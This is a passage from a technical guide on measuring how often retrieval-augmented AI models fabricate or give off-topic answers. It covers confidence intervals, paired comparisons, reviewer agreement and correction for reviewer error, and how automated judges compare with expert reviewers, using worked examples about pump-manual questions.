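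Although accuracy rose after the repairs, experts found that 36.3% of the passages Llama cited in its answers to 27 published clinical cases were still irrelevant. The new queries could also repeat the model's mistakes. In one case, Llama first suggested parvovirus, so the new query was about parvovirus and the search missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

### A radiology study with a different result

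In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 104 multiple-choice questions, each with a report that another model had compiled from searches of Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site. One radiologist judged the report relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions (46%), but average accuracy still rose from 67% without retrieval to 75% with it.

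Most of the gain came from the 48 questions with relevant reports, on which accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Accuracy on the other 56, calculated from these figures, rose only from about 66% to 70%. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the largest models gained little. OpenAI's o3 rose from 86% to 88%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%.

The two studies used different tasks. When given four options, a model can pick the right diagnosis from partial evidence or by ruling out the other three. Kim and colleagues' experts checked every statement in free-text answers, so one false detail was enough to fail an answer.

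The systems also differed. Kim and colleagues' conventional system searched a vast mixed corpus once and passed the results straight to the model. The radiology system searched a single specialist site separately for each answer option, reworded searches that found too little, and summarised the evidence for and against each option. Wind and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searched the same site without these steps, which raised average accuracy only from 67% to 69%. The extra steps therefore seem to account for most of the improvement.

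Kim and colleagues also defined "relevant" more loosely than the radiologist did. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported one essential fact, whatever else it contained, and found at least one relevant passage for 69% of their medical questions. The radiologist rejected a whole report if any of it was incorrect or off topic, so some of the 56 rejected reports may have contained useful evidence. Hardly any of Kim and colleagues' questions would have passed the radiologist's test, because on average 12 or 13 of the 16 passages were irrelevant.

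## Turning expert labels into failure rates

The team has to calculate a failure rate from the experts' labels and estimate how far off that rate could be.

### Claims, answers and questions

In an invented example, the utility's engineers draw 400 questions at random from the assistant's log and label the replies. They then label a more cautious version's replies to the same questions.

| | Current version | Cautious version |
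|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 400 |
| Refusals | 40 | 160 |
| Answers given | 360 | 240 |
| Claims in those answers | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Fabricated claims | 30 | 22 |
| Answers with a fabricated claim | 24 | 18 |
| **Rate per claim** | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| **Rate per question** | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| **Rate per answer given** | 6.7% | 7.5% |

The cautious version looks better per question because it refuses so often, but the answers it gives are slightly worse. An engineer reading an answer needs the rate per answer given, while a manager estimating how many fabrications will reach staff each month needs the rate per question.

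The choice of denominator also matters for real products. In the legal study by Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI did much better than GPT-4 per question but hardly any better per direct answer. A team should therefore report fabrications alongside wrongful refusals, with the refusals given as a share of the questions the documents can answer.

Failure rates per claim and per answer differ mainly because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If an answer makes 12 independent claims that are each 97% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.97¹², or 69%.

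The medical study shows a similar gap. Kim and colleagues found that 95% to 97% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a retrieved passage were factual, but only 62% of its answers with retrieval were factual throughout. Across both models, the experts judged about 20 statements per answer. If 96% of statements were right and errors were independent, 44% of 20-statement answers would be free of errors. The observed 62% may be higher because errors cluster, as when a model misunderstands a drug and gets several statements about it wrong. Statements without a citation may also have had a different error rate.

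Even "rate per claim" is ambiguous. Suppose one answer makes a single claim, which is false, and another makes 19 claims, all true. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 1 in 20, or 5%, but averaging the two answers' error rates (100% and 0%) gives 50%. Kim and colleagues pooled passages to measure citation precision and averaged over questions for most other measures, so readers have to check which method produced each figure.

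Off-topic answers have no rate per claim, since every claim in one may be true. The team should count them per answer given.

### How much a rate could vary by chance

The engineers found fabrications in 24 of 400 replies, but another 400 questions from the same log might have produced 19 or 30. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's true rate. The textbook formula for an observed rate *r* among *n* questions is

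*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. Here the interval is 6% ± 2.3 percentage points, or 3.7% to 8.3%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable when failures are rare. If the engineers found no fabrications in 100 replies, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, implying that the assistant never fabricates anything. With one to three fabrications in 100, the lower end would be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

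One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

centre = (*r* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The extra terms move the centre slightly towards 50% and keep both ends between 0% and 100%. For 24 fabrications in 400, the centre is 6.4% and the half-width 2.4 points, so the interval runs from about 4.1% to 8.8%.

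*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula, which works well for tests with thousands of questions. At 400 questions, the two methods differ by only about half a percentage point at each end of the interval. The difference is larger when a team reports separate rates for small groups of questions.

If experts find no fabrications in 100 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives a quick estimate of this limit, so a team that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs at least 300 replies without a fabrication. The Wilson interval for none in 100 has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7%, mainly because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

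### Ten runs of one question

A team can easily get 400 answers by asking 40 questions ten times each, but the repeated answers may add little information. If the search can't find section 9.2 of the K40 manual, the question about the relief valve will probably fail all ten times. The team would then learn almost nothing from the tenth failure about how the assistant would handle a question about the K60's seals.

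Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because the test uses only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging over reruns reduces only prediction noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Asking four times halves it, and further reruns can reduce it by at most two thirds in total.

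Miller's solution is to calculate a failure rate for each question first and then measure how much those rates vary. For *k* questions with failure rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ and an average of *r*, the standard error is

√(Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*)² / (*k*(*k* − 1)))

Suppose the 40 questions, asked ten times each, produce 24 fabrications. The standard error depends on where they fell:

| Distribution of the 24 fabrications | Standard error |
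|---|---|
| 13 questions failed once, four failed twice and one failed three times | 1.2 points |
| Two questions failed every time and one failed four times | 3.6 points |

Treating the 400 answers as independent would give 1.2 points in both cases. That is about right for the scattered failures but only a third of the correct value for the concentrated ones, which a team should expect if certain passages are hard to find. The formula can't be used for the cardiology study because it asked a single question 600 times, which makes *k* − 1 zero.

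Different questions can also be related, for example if they are about the same manual or come from the same conversation. Miller analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts and found that accounting for the shared texts tripled the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes this adjustment from a table of individual results. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual adjustment still gives unreliable intervals when the test is small.

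### Comparing two versions

A team that changes its assistant should ask both versions the same questions and compare the results question by question. Suppose the utility gives the model fewer passages and fabrications fall from 24 to 14 in 400 answers, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points. If the team treats the results as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.4 to 5.4 points, so the change may have had no effect.

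Comparing the two versions question by question gives a clearer result. Both failed on the same 12 questions, which therefore don't help show which version is better. Only the old version failed on another 12, and only the new one failed on 2. If each version were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split at least this uneven would happen only 1.3% of the time. The interval for the improvement narrows to between 0.7 and 4.3 points.

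Wang calculates how much paired comparisons and repeated runs help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and their results are treated as unrelated samples, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many reruns reduces it to between 2 and 4.

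### Matching the rate to real traffic

A test set usually contains a higher proportion of hard questions than users ask. Suppose the utility tests its assistant on 200 questions that the manuals cover and 200 that they don't. The assistant fails on 6 of the covered questions (3%) and 60 of the uncovered ones (30%), so its failure rate on the test is 16.5%.

To estimate the rate in real use, the team weights each group's failure rate by its share of live questions:

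overall rate = Σ (share of live questions × failure rate)

Suppose an assistant fails on 3% of the questions its corpus covers and 30% of those it doesn't. If 10% of live questions are uncovered, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%. In the computer science course described earlier, 86% of questions needed material that the corpus lacked, so the same two failure rates would give an overall rate of 26%.

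The team also needs evidence for the shares. If the 10% comes from a sample of 100 live questions, its Wilson interval is 5.5% to 17.4%, and that uncertainty alone could put the overall rate between 4.5% and 7.7%. The team can reduce it with little work by classifying more questions from the log, because nobody has to review the answers.

The failure rates add their own uncertainty. The standard error of the weighted rate is

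√(Σ share² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

which is 1.1 points here. Most of it comes from the covered questions because they have 90% of the weight. A team that mainly wants an accurate overall rate should therefore review more ordinary questions, even though the uncovered ones produce more failures.

Weighting can correct the mix of question types but not differences within a type. If the experts wrote unusually tricky questions about the manuals, the 3% will be too high for ordinary covered questions, however the types are weighted. Magesh and colleagues report the highest accuracy on questions with a false premise, which made up 11% of their test, and lower accuracy on the kinds of question that lawyers ask in practice. A test with more false-premise questions could have raised the legal tools' measured accuracy.

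### What agreement statistics measure

These calculations assume the experts' labels are correct. Having two experts label some of the same answers partly tests that assumption. The two engineers each marked 10 of the same 100 answers as fabricated, but only 5 answers were marked by both. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, was 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

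alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The engineers disagreed on 10 of the 100 answers, so observed disagreement is 0.10. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from their 200, without replacement, differ. With 20 "fabricated" and 180 "not fabricated" labels, that is 2 × (20/200) × (180/199), or 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

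Alpha is more flexible. According to *K-Alpha Calculator*, it works with any number of reviewers and with ranked labels such as the severity grades, where confusing 1 with 3 should count as a bigger disagreement than confusing 1 with 2. It can also handle missing labels, which helps when experts skip some answers.

But alpha doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. Suppose one engineer marks 15 answers as fabricated and the other marks only 5, all among those 15. They again disagree on 10 answers and use "fabricated" 20 times in total, so alpha is still 0.45, but here they disagree because one engineer is stricter. Comparing how often each reviewer uses each label reveals this.

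Agreement also depends on what experts are asked to judge. In the medical study, alpha was 0.926 for evidence selection (95% interval 0.906 to 0.944) and 0.512 for factuality (0.372 to 0.636). For evidence selection, reviewers compared a reference with a passage and judged whether one came from the other. For factuality, doctors judged whether a statement was consistent with an expert's answer or established medical knowledge, which leaves much more room for interpretation. To limit the effect of individual strictness, Kim and colleagues had the same doctor judge all four answers to a question. A strict doctor would then mark down every system, which affects the comparison between systems less than it affects their individual failure rates.

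Low agreement can mean that the codebook is unclear or that reviewers made mistakes, but experts can also legitimately differ. If two doctors want different things from the same answer, an assistant can't satisfy both. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in a large medical evaluation, and argues that such disagreement limits how well any system can score.

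If experts still disagree after comparing their evidence, the team should publish a range. In the example of the two engineers, the range would run from 5%, the share of answers both marked as fabricated, to 15%, the share at least one of them marked. A single figure of 10% would hide how much the rate depends on whose standard the reader accepts.

### Errors that nobody reported

Two reviewers who agree perfectly can still miss the same errors. The organiser can estimate how many they miss by planting some errors and counting how many of those the reviewers find.

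Suppose the organiser inserts a fabricated detail into each of 50 sound answers and mixes them with real answers. The engineers flag 30 of the 50, so their **sensitivity**, the share of fabricated answers they flag, is 60%, with a Wilson interval of 46% to 72%. The organiser also includes 200 answers that other experts have confirmed as sound, and the engineers flag 2 of them. Their **specificity**, the share of sound answers they leave alone, is 99%.

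The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones. Reviewers will easily spot a pump that obviously doesn't exist, and the team will overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity to real errors. The organiser should plant several kinds of error and measure sensitivity separately for each, since reviewers who notice a misused term may never check a reference. The organiser must exclude the planted errors when calculating the assistant's failure rate.

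The team can now correct the observed 6%. The engineers' flags include real fabrications that they caught and sound answers that they flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges but which works equally well for people:

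true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the utility, this is (0.06 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05/0.59, or about 8.5%. So about 34 of the 400 replies contained fabrications. The engineers caught about 20 of them, missed about 14, and wrongly flagged about 4 sound replies.

The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for this. With 50 planted errors and 200 sound answers, it runs from about 3.5% to 14%, more than twice the width of the original interval. Publishing "8.5%" without the interval would make the corrected rate look far more precise than it is.

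False alarms matter most when failures are rare. With these reviewers, mistaken flags outnumber missed fabrications when the true rate is below 2.4%, so the observed rate is too high. Above 2.4%, the observed rate is too low. If the engineers wrongly flagged 7% of sound answers instead of 1%, an observed rate of 6% would give a corrected rate of about −2%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The denominator is then close to zero.

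The simplest remedy for false alarms is to have a second expert check every flagged answer. If that expert confirms 20 of the 24 flags, the confirmed rate is 5%, and dividing it by the sensitivity of 60% gives an estimated rate of 8.3%. This assumes that the second expert doesn't reject any real fabrications.

Sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in its own estimates for automated checks. If the engineers have a 60% chance of spotting each fabricated claim, and spot each one independently, they have an 84% chance of flagging an answer with two. Dividing a rate per answer by a sensitivity per claim would then overestimate the number of failures.

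The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same throughout the review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of review comments after checking its AI classifier on only 164 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is also doubtful for human reviewers, because they get tired.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

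Two independent reviewers can provide an estimate without planted errors. Suppose one engineer finds 18 real errors in a set of answers and another finds 16, and 12 of these are the same. The second engineer found 12 of the first engineer's 18 errors, or two thirds. If that engineer found two thirds of all the errors, the 16 they found imply a total of 24:

estimated total = 18 × 16 / 12 = 24

Together the engineers found 18 + 16 − 12, or 22 errors, so both probably missed about 2 more. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

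The method assumes that whether one engineer finds an error doesn't affect how likely the other is to find it. If both tend to miss the same kinds of errors, the estimate will be too low. For example, if 20 references are fabricated and neither engineer opens the references, the calculation still gives 24 errors, while the real total is about 44. This is a serious risk because experts rarely check citations unprompted.

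The estimate can also be too high. If one engineer concentrates on numbers and the other on terminology, they will find few of the same errors. With only 4 shared errors instead of 12, the formula would give 72. False alarms also raise the estimate, since two reviewers are unlikely to wrongly flag the same statement. The team should confirm the errors before counting them, and use planted errors to look for blind spots.

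### What a report must state

A reader needs the following information to judge a failure rate or calculate a different one:

- **The assistant and its documents:** the product version, the date of the corpus, and the dates on which the team ran the questions.
- **The questions:** where they came from, how the team chose them, and how many there were of each type.
- **The failure:** its definition, with the codebook, and separate counts for off-topic answers, fabricated content and each grade of severity.
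- **The counts behind every percentage:** the number of failures and what the team divided by, including how it treated refusals.
- **The uncertainty:** the interval, the method used to calculate it, the number of different questions, and the number of runs of each.
- **The weights:** the failure rate for each type of question, the share of live traffic assigned to it, and the evidence for that share.
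- **The reviewers:** how many there were, what they were experts in, how long they had, and whether they used a checklist.
- **The agreement:** how many answers two people labelled, a table of their original labels, kappa or alpha, and the number of disputes left unresolved.
- **The missed errors:** how the team estimated them, with the observed and corrected rates side by side. If it made no estimate, the report should state that the observed rate may be too low.

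## Using automated judges alongside experts

At ten minutes per answer, an engineer would need more than 800 hours to review 5,000 answers. An automated judge, a language model or smaller classifier that labels answers in place of a person, can label them all. The errors it can detect depend on the inputs the team gives it. A judge that receives the answer and the retrieved passages but not the user's question can't detect that an answer is off-topic.

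### Faithfulness and relevance scores

Two common scores come from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023). To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Answer relevance ignores the passages. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. An embedding model then compares each of these with the user's question, *q*, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

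answer relevance = (1/*n*) Σ similarity(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

This automates the covered-question test for redirection, except that a human reviewer compares what two questions mean and the score compares their embeddings. The how-to answer might generate "How do I test the K40's relief valve?", which will score as quite similar to the engineer's question about how often to test it. The relevance scores below are invented:

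| Answer | What the search returned | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every 12 months, or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C." | K40 manual, section 9.2 | 2/2 | 0.95 |
| "Raise the discharge pressure slowly. The relief valve should open at 10 bar." | K40 manual, section 9.3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| "Every 12 months, or every 6 months if the liquid runs above 80 °C." | K40 manual, section 9.3 | 0/2 | 0.95 |
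| "Every 24 months." | K60 manual, section 7.1, in a passage that doesn't name the pump | 1/1 | 0.95 |

The how-to answer is perfectly faithful, and its relevance score is low only compared with the others. A team that set the pass mark at 0.75 would accept it. The third answer is true, but it scores zero for faithfulness because the search didn't retrieve section 9.2. The wrong-pump answer is the most dangerous of the four, yet it scores as well as the sound one.

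*Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system that screens for breaches of environmental law, points out the same weakness. A report that cites a wrongly retrieved condition can still count as faithful, so the researchers added a separate check of whether the evidence concerns the right plant.

Faithfulness scores also penalise proper refusals. No passage contains the sentence "The manuals do not give the valve's lifetime", so it counts as unsupported. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, calculated Ragas faithfulness for 20 responses to three-part questions, where the source material often covered only some of the parts. Every response lost marks, including the five that Mohammadi judged free of unsupported claims.

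### Small trained detectors

Running a large language model on every answer is slow and costly, so some teams train a small model for one narrow task. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built a detector with 4 billion parameters. It receives a document and a claim, but not the user's question, then labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated" and gives a reason based on the document.

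To create training data, the researchers had a larger model write one claim for each of 86,024 web documents. Half the claims followed from their documents, and the rest contradicted them or added something. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion then each classified the claims and explained its answers. The researchers trained the detector to prefer the 32-billion-parameter model's responses, after removing cases where that model got the label wrong or where two other models didn't both prefer its response.

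Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated claims a detector catches and the share of grounded claims it passes, so random guessing would score 50%. On this measure, HalluGuard scored 84.0% on responses from Niu and colleagues' *RAGTruth*, but the model it was trained from scored 83.7%. Across eleven datasets, training raised the average from 73.8% to 75.7%. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, HalluGuard scored 60.0%, and none of the 18 models in the comparison reached 61%. A detector with good general scores may therefore not work well in a team's own field.

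*RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong, 2025) describes small detectors in use at the bank OCBC. One checks each sentence of an answer before the user sees it. It processed 19 sentences per second, compared with 0.08 for Ragas faithfulness, which ran on a 70-billion-parameter model and more powerful hardware. On the bank's own documents, neither was clearly more accurate. Ragas scored higher on F1, a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, but the small detector was better at ranking unsupported text as more suspect than supported text.

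The bank's detectors are designed to pass any sentence that the passages support, even if it is irrelevant to the question, and to flag any sentence that the passages don't support, even if it is true. If the utility used one of these detectors to block unsupported sentences, engineers would still see the how-to answer, but they wouldn't see the correct test interval whenever the search missed section 9.2.

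### How far judges agree with experts

Developers often use automated judges without checking whether experts would agree with them. Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) note in *RAGalyst* that researchers rarely compare such scores with human judgement. In an early test of Ragas, people and the software each chose the better of two answers, and they agreed on 95% of pairs for faithfulness and 78% for relevance. But the less relevant answers were deliberately incomplete ones written by ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show whether the relevance score can detect a redirected answer.

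More recent comparisons use answers from working systems. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), an LLM judge and two domain experts agreed on whether a hallucination was present in 88% of 60 conversation turns. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many turns contained a hallucination, because chance agreement is high when hallucinations are rare.

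Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, put 150 questions in the style of surgical patients to four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash: the plain model, one with retrieval, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one with both retrieval and fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a clinician who didn't know which version had written each answer then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for hallucination. Both compared the answers with reference answers, whereas Ragas measures faithfulness against the retrieved passages.

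The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the clinician's, which is 1 if the two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It also gives the standard deviation of the clinician's scores, which measures how spread out they were.

| Version | Faithfulness: correlation | Faithfulness: spread | Hallucination: correlation | Hallucination: spread |
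|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.901 | 1.64 | 0.901 | 1.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.882 | 1.10 | 0.725 | 0.77 |
| Retrieval | 0.821 | 0.94 | 0.802 | 0.64 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuned | 0.734 | 0.69 | 0.813 | 0.52 |

Agreement was highest for the plain model, and Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. But the plain model's answers also varied most in quality, which made them easier to rank. When almost every answer gets a similar score, small disagreements can change the ranking. The faithfulness correlations fall in the same order as the spread of the scores, but for hallucination the fine-tuned model has the lowest correlation without having the narrowest spread, so another factor may also be involved. With only one clinician, the study can't separate the automated judge's errors from that person's own quirks.

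*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) gives a clearer example of how the spread of scores affects correlation. Three people and a judge rated 100 answers from a working system on a five-point scale, scoring faithfulness and relevance separately. The judge's average error was nearly the same for faithfulness (0.18 points) and relevance (0.17). But the correlation was 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.78 for relevance, because people had given nearly every answer close to full marks for faithfulness.

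### Why correlation does not show that a judge's rate is right

Suppose an expert scores 100 answers for hallucination, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Eighty get a 1, fifteen get a 2 and five get a 3. A judge scores every answer exactly one point higher. The correlation between their scores is 1. But if a score of 3 or more counts as a failure, the expert's failure rate is 5% and the judge's is 20%.

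Real judges can differ by even more. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge its own answers to the three-part questions, then replaced the judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share of answerable parts judged to have an unsupported addition rose from 25% to 56%, although the answers hadn't changed. Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than a small Llama model did when Haiku was the judge, but 2 points fewer when Sonnet was, and the 2-point difference could be due to chance.

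Similar hallucination rates don't prove that a judge is right, because the judge and the experts may have flagged different answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with three surgeons on 650 answers about mouth cancer. The judge flagged hallucinations in 18.2% of the answers and the surgeons in 16.5%. The correlation between the judge and the surgeons on accuracy was 0.81.

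Vollmer and colleagues tried to hide which answers came from a system with retrieval, but the surgeons could tell 98.5% of the time and may have marked those answers more generously. A judge with the same bias would also agree with the surgeons. The researchers therefore rely most on measures that need no judgement, such as whether the place an answer cites was among the retrieved passages.

A score can correlate with expert ratings without measuring the answers. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, imagines a score that measures only how difficult each question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the score would correlate with experts' ratings, but it would give every assistant the same result. In Brabant's test on 96 questions about a company's documents, a score meant to measure retrieval correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers.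 Brabant doubts that retrieval alone explains this and recommends testing judges on answers from at least two systems.

To trust a judge's failure rate, a team needs a table comparing the judge's flags with the experts' flags on the same answers. The team can use the table to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then correct the failure rate as it would for human reviewers.

### Benchmarks of hard cases

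*FaithBench* (2024) tests detectors on article summaries on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. Most had a balanced accuracy near 50%, and GPT-4o scored 56%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used a different prompting method on the same benchmark, which raised GPT-4o's score to 79.5%. The best judge, o3-mini-high, scored 84.0% with this method.

A judge that catches 84% of failures and passes 84% of sound answers would still leave experts with many false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 answers are failures, it would flag 42 of them and 152 sound answers, so only about one in five flagged answers would be a failure.

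Some of those false alarms may be real errors that the benchmark's annotators missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries whose original labels differed from language models' judgments. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of these cases in one dataset and 73% in another, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels.

Benchmarks also define the task differently. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of such benchmarks, observes that methods called "hallucination detection" are often trained and tested on substantially different problems. Few of these benchmarks help with off-topic answers. RAGBench, a set of 100,000 examples described in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), has separate labels for relevance and adherence to the source, but its relevance score is for the retrieved passages, not the answer. Brabant's rating scale covers off-topic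 answers and ranks them lowest, below factually incorrect ones. But because it is a single scale, a judge's overall correlation with it can't show how well the judge detects off-topic answers.

### Turning expert criteria into instructions

A judge needs written instructions, and developers rarely know enough about the subject to write them alone. Szymanski and colleagues observed a university team that first drafted criteria from online advice about good teaching consultations and found them too generic. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts learned how the judge would use the criteria, edited the draft, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions of the same chatbot answers, and finally tried the chatbot.

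Comparing the experts' scores with the judge's was the most productive step. When the experts disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. But the team couldn't rerun the judge during a workshop, so nobody could see whether an edit had helped, and most changes stayed small. One expert suggested making edits live and watching the scores change.

The developers later tried different prompts until the judge's rankings came closer to those of experts and developers. They found that adding unrelated content to the prompt could shift the scores. They also questioned criteria on which nearly every answer got full marks, since these didn't help them choose between models. That reasoning makes sense for comparing models but not for checking safety. The utility's team should keep testing whether its assistant cites nonexistent sections, even though it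 might go months without doing so.

For the pump manuals, the first draft of the judge's instructions might be "Is the answer relevant?" An engineer who saw the judge pass the how-to answer could replace this with "Write down the question this answer best answers. If the user asked when or how often and the answer explains how, mark it off-topic." The team should immediately rerun the judge on the examples that prompted the change, then test the final instructions on expert-labelled answers that nobody used while writing them, because wording that fits a dozen familiar examples may not work on new ones.

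The instructions also need a label for every kind of failure that matters. *Catching One in Five* examines a judge for an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The judge could score only how well the assistant understood the customer, its tone ("brand voice") and its personalisation. It wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 of them under brand voice. None stopped a release, because the software that approved releases didn't use the judge's scores.

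Adding a label can at first lower the agreement between a judge and hand labels. Mohammadi's judge agreed closely with hand labels on 30 parts of answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). After Mohammadi added a label for answers with an unsupported addition, kappa was 0.45 on another 30 parts, and clearer rules raised it to only 0.52 on a third set. The hardest cases were slight exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no", and both Mohammadi and the judge made mistakes on these. Kappa measured under old instructions is therefore a poor guide to agreement under new ones. *AGO AI Quality Gate* also measures agreement again in every new field where a team uses a judge.

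### Dividing the work

Ordinary software can catch some errors without an automated judge or an expert. It can look up whether a cited section, such as 14.3, exists, and it will check every reference. Experts seldom made such checks without a checklist.

| Error | Who should check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cited document, section or table doesn't exist | Software, on every answer | "K40 manual, section 14.3" |
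| A quotation doesn't match the source | Software, on every answer | A sentence that appears nowhere in the manual |
| The source is for the wrong product or edition | Software if every passage carries a label, otherwise an expert | The K60's interval in an answer about the K40 |
| The passage doesn't support the claim | A judge, with experts checking a sample | "It should open at 12 bar" |
| The answer addresses another question | A judge, with experts checking a sample | How to test the valve instead of how often |
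| The answer misses the main point | An expert | Advice on testing the valve that leaves out the hour of cooling |
| The mechanism is wrong | An expert | A rotor-noise answer that explains the wrong kind of noise |
| The assistant misread what the user wanted | An expert | A benefit "in normal running" that arises only in a crash |

The limits of automated judges will shift as models improve, but even a better model can't use evidence it never receives. For instance, a judge that reads one answer at a time will have trouble detecting conversational drift. The judge for food orders was moderately good at catching invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, which are visible in a single message, but it rarely caught problems that required comparing several turns.

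### A two-stage audit

Suppose the utility's assistant gives 5,000 answers, and the judge flags 500 of them as failures. The engineers have time to review 500 answers. Drawing 200 at random from the flagged answers and 300 from the rest is a better plan than reading everything the judge flagged. The organiser mixes the two groups so that the engineers don't know which answers the judge flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
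|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Reviewed by experts | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Failures found | 80 (40%) | 6 (2%) | 86 |
| Estimated failures among all answers | 200 | 90 | 290 |

If 40% of the 500 flagged answers are failures, that makes about 200 failures. If 2% of the other 4,500 answers are failures, that adds about 90. The estimated failure rate is therefore 290 out of 5,000, or 5.8%, and the judge flagged 200 of the 290 failures, or about 69%.

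Three simpler calculations would give the wrong failure rate. The judge flagged 10% of answers, but most of those flags were false alarms. Counting only the failures among flagged answers gives 4%, which leaves out the failures the judge missed. Dividing the 86 failures by the 500 reviewed answers gives 17%, which is too high because the engineers deliberately reviewed a much larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones.

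The unflagged sample is indispensable because the flagged answers contain no information about what the judge missed. In each row below, the engineers confirm the same 80 of 200 flagged answers:

| Failures in the 300 unflagged answers | Estimated failures missed | Overall failure rate | Share the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 90 | 5.8% | 69% |
| 30 | 450 | 13.0% | 31% |

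A team that reviewed only flagged answers couldn't tell these three situations apart, or tell whether flags fell because the assistant had improved or because its failures had become harder for the judge to detect.

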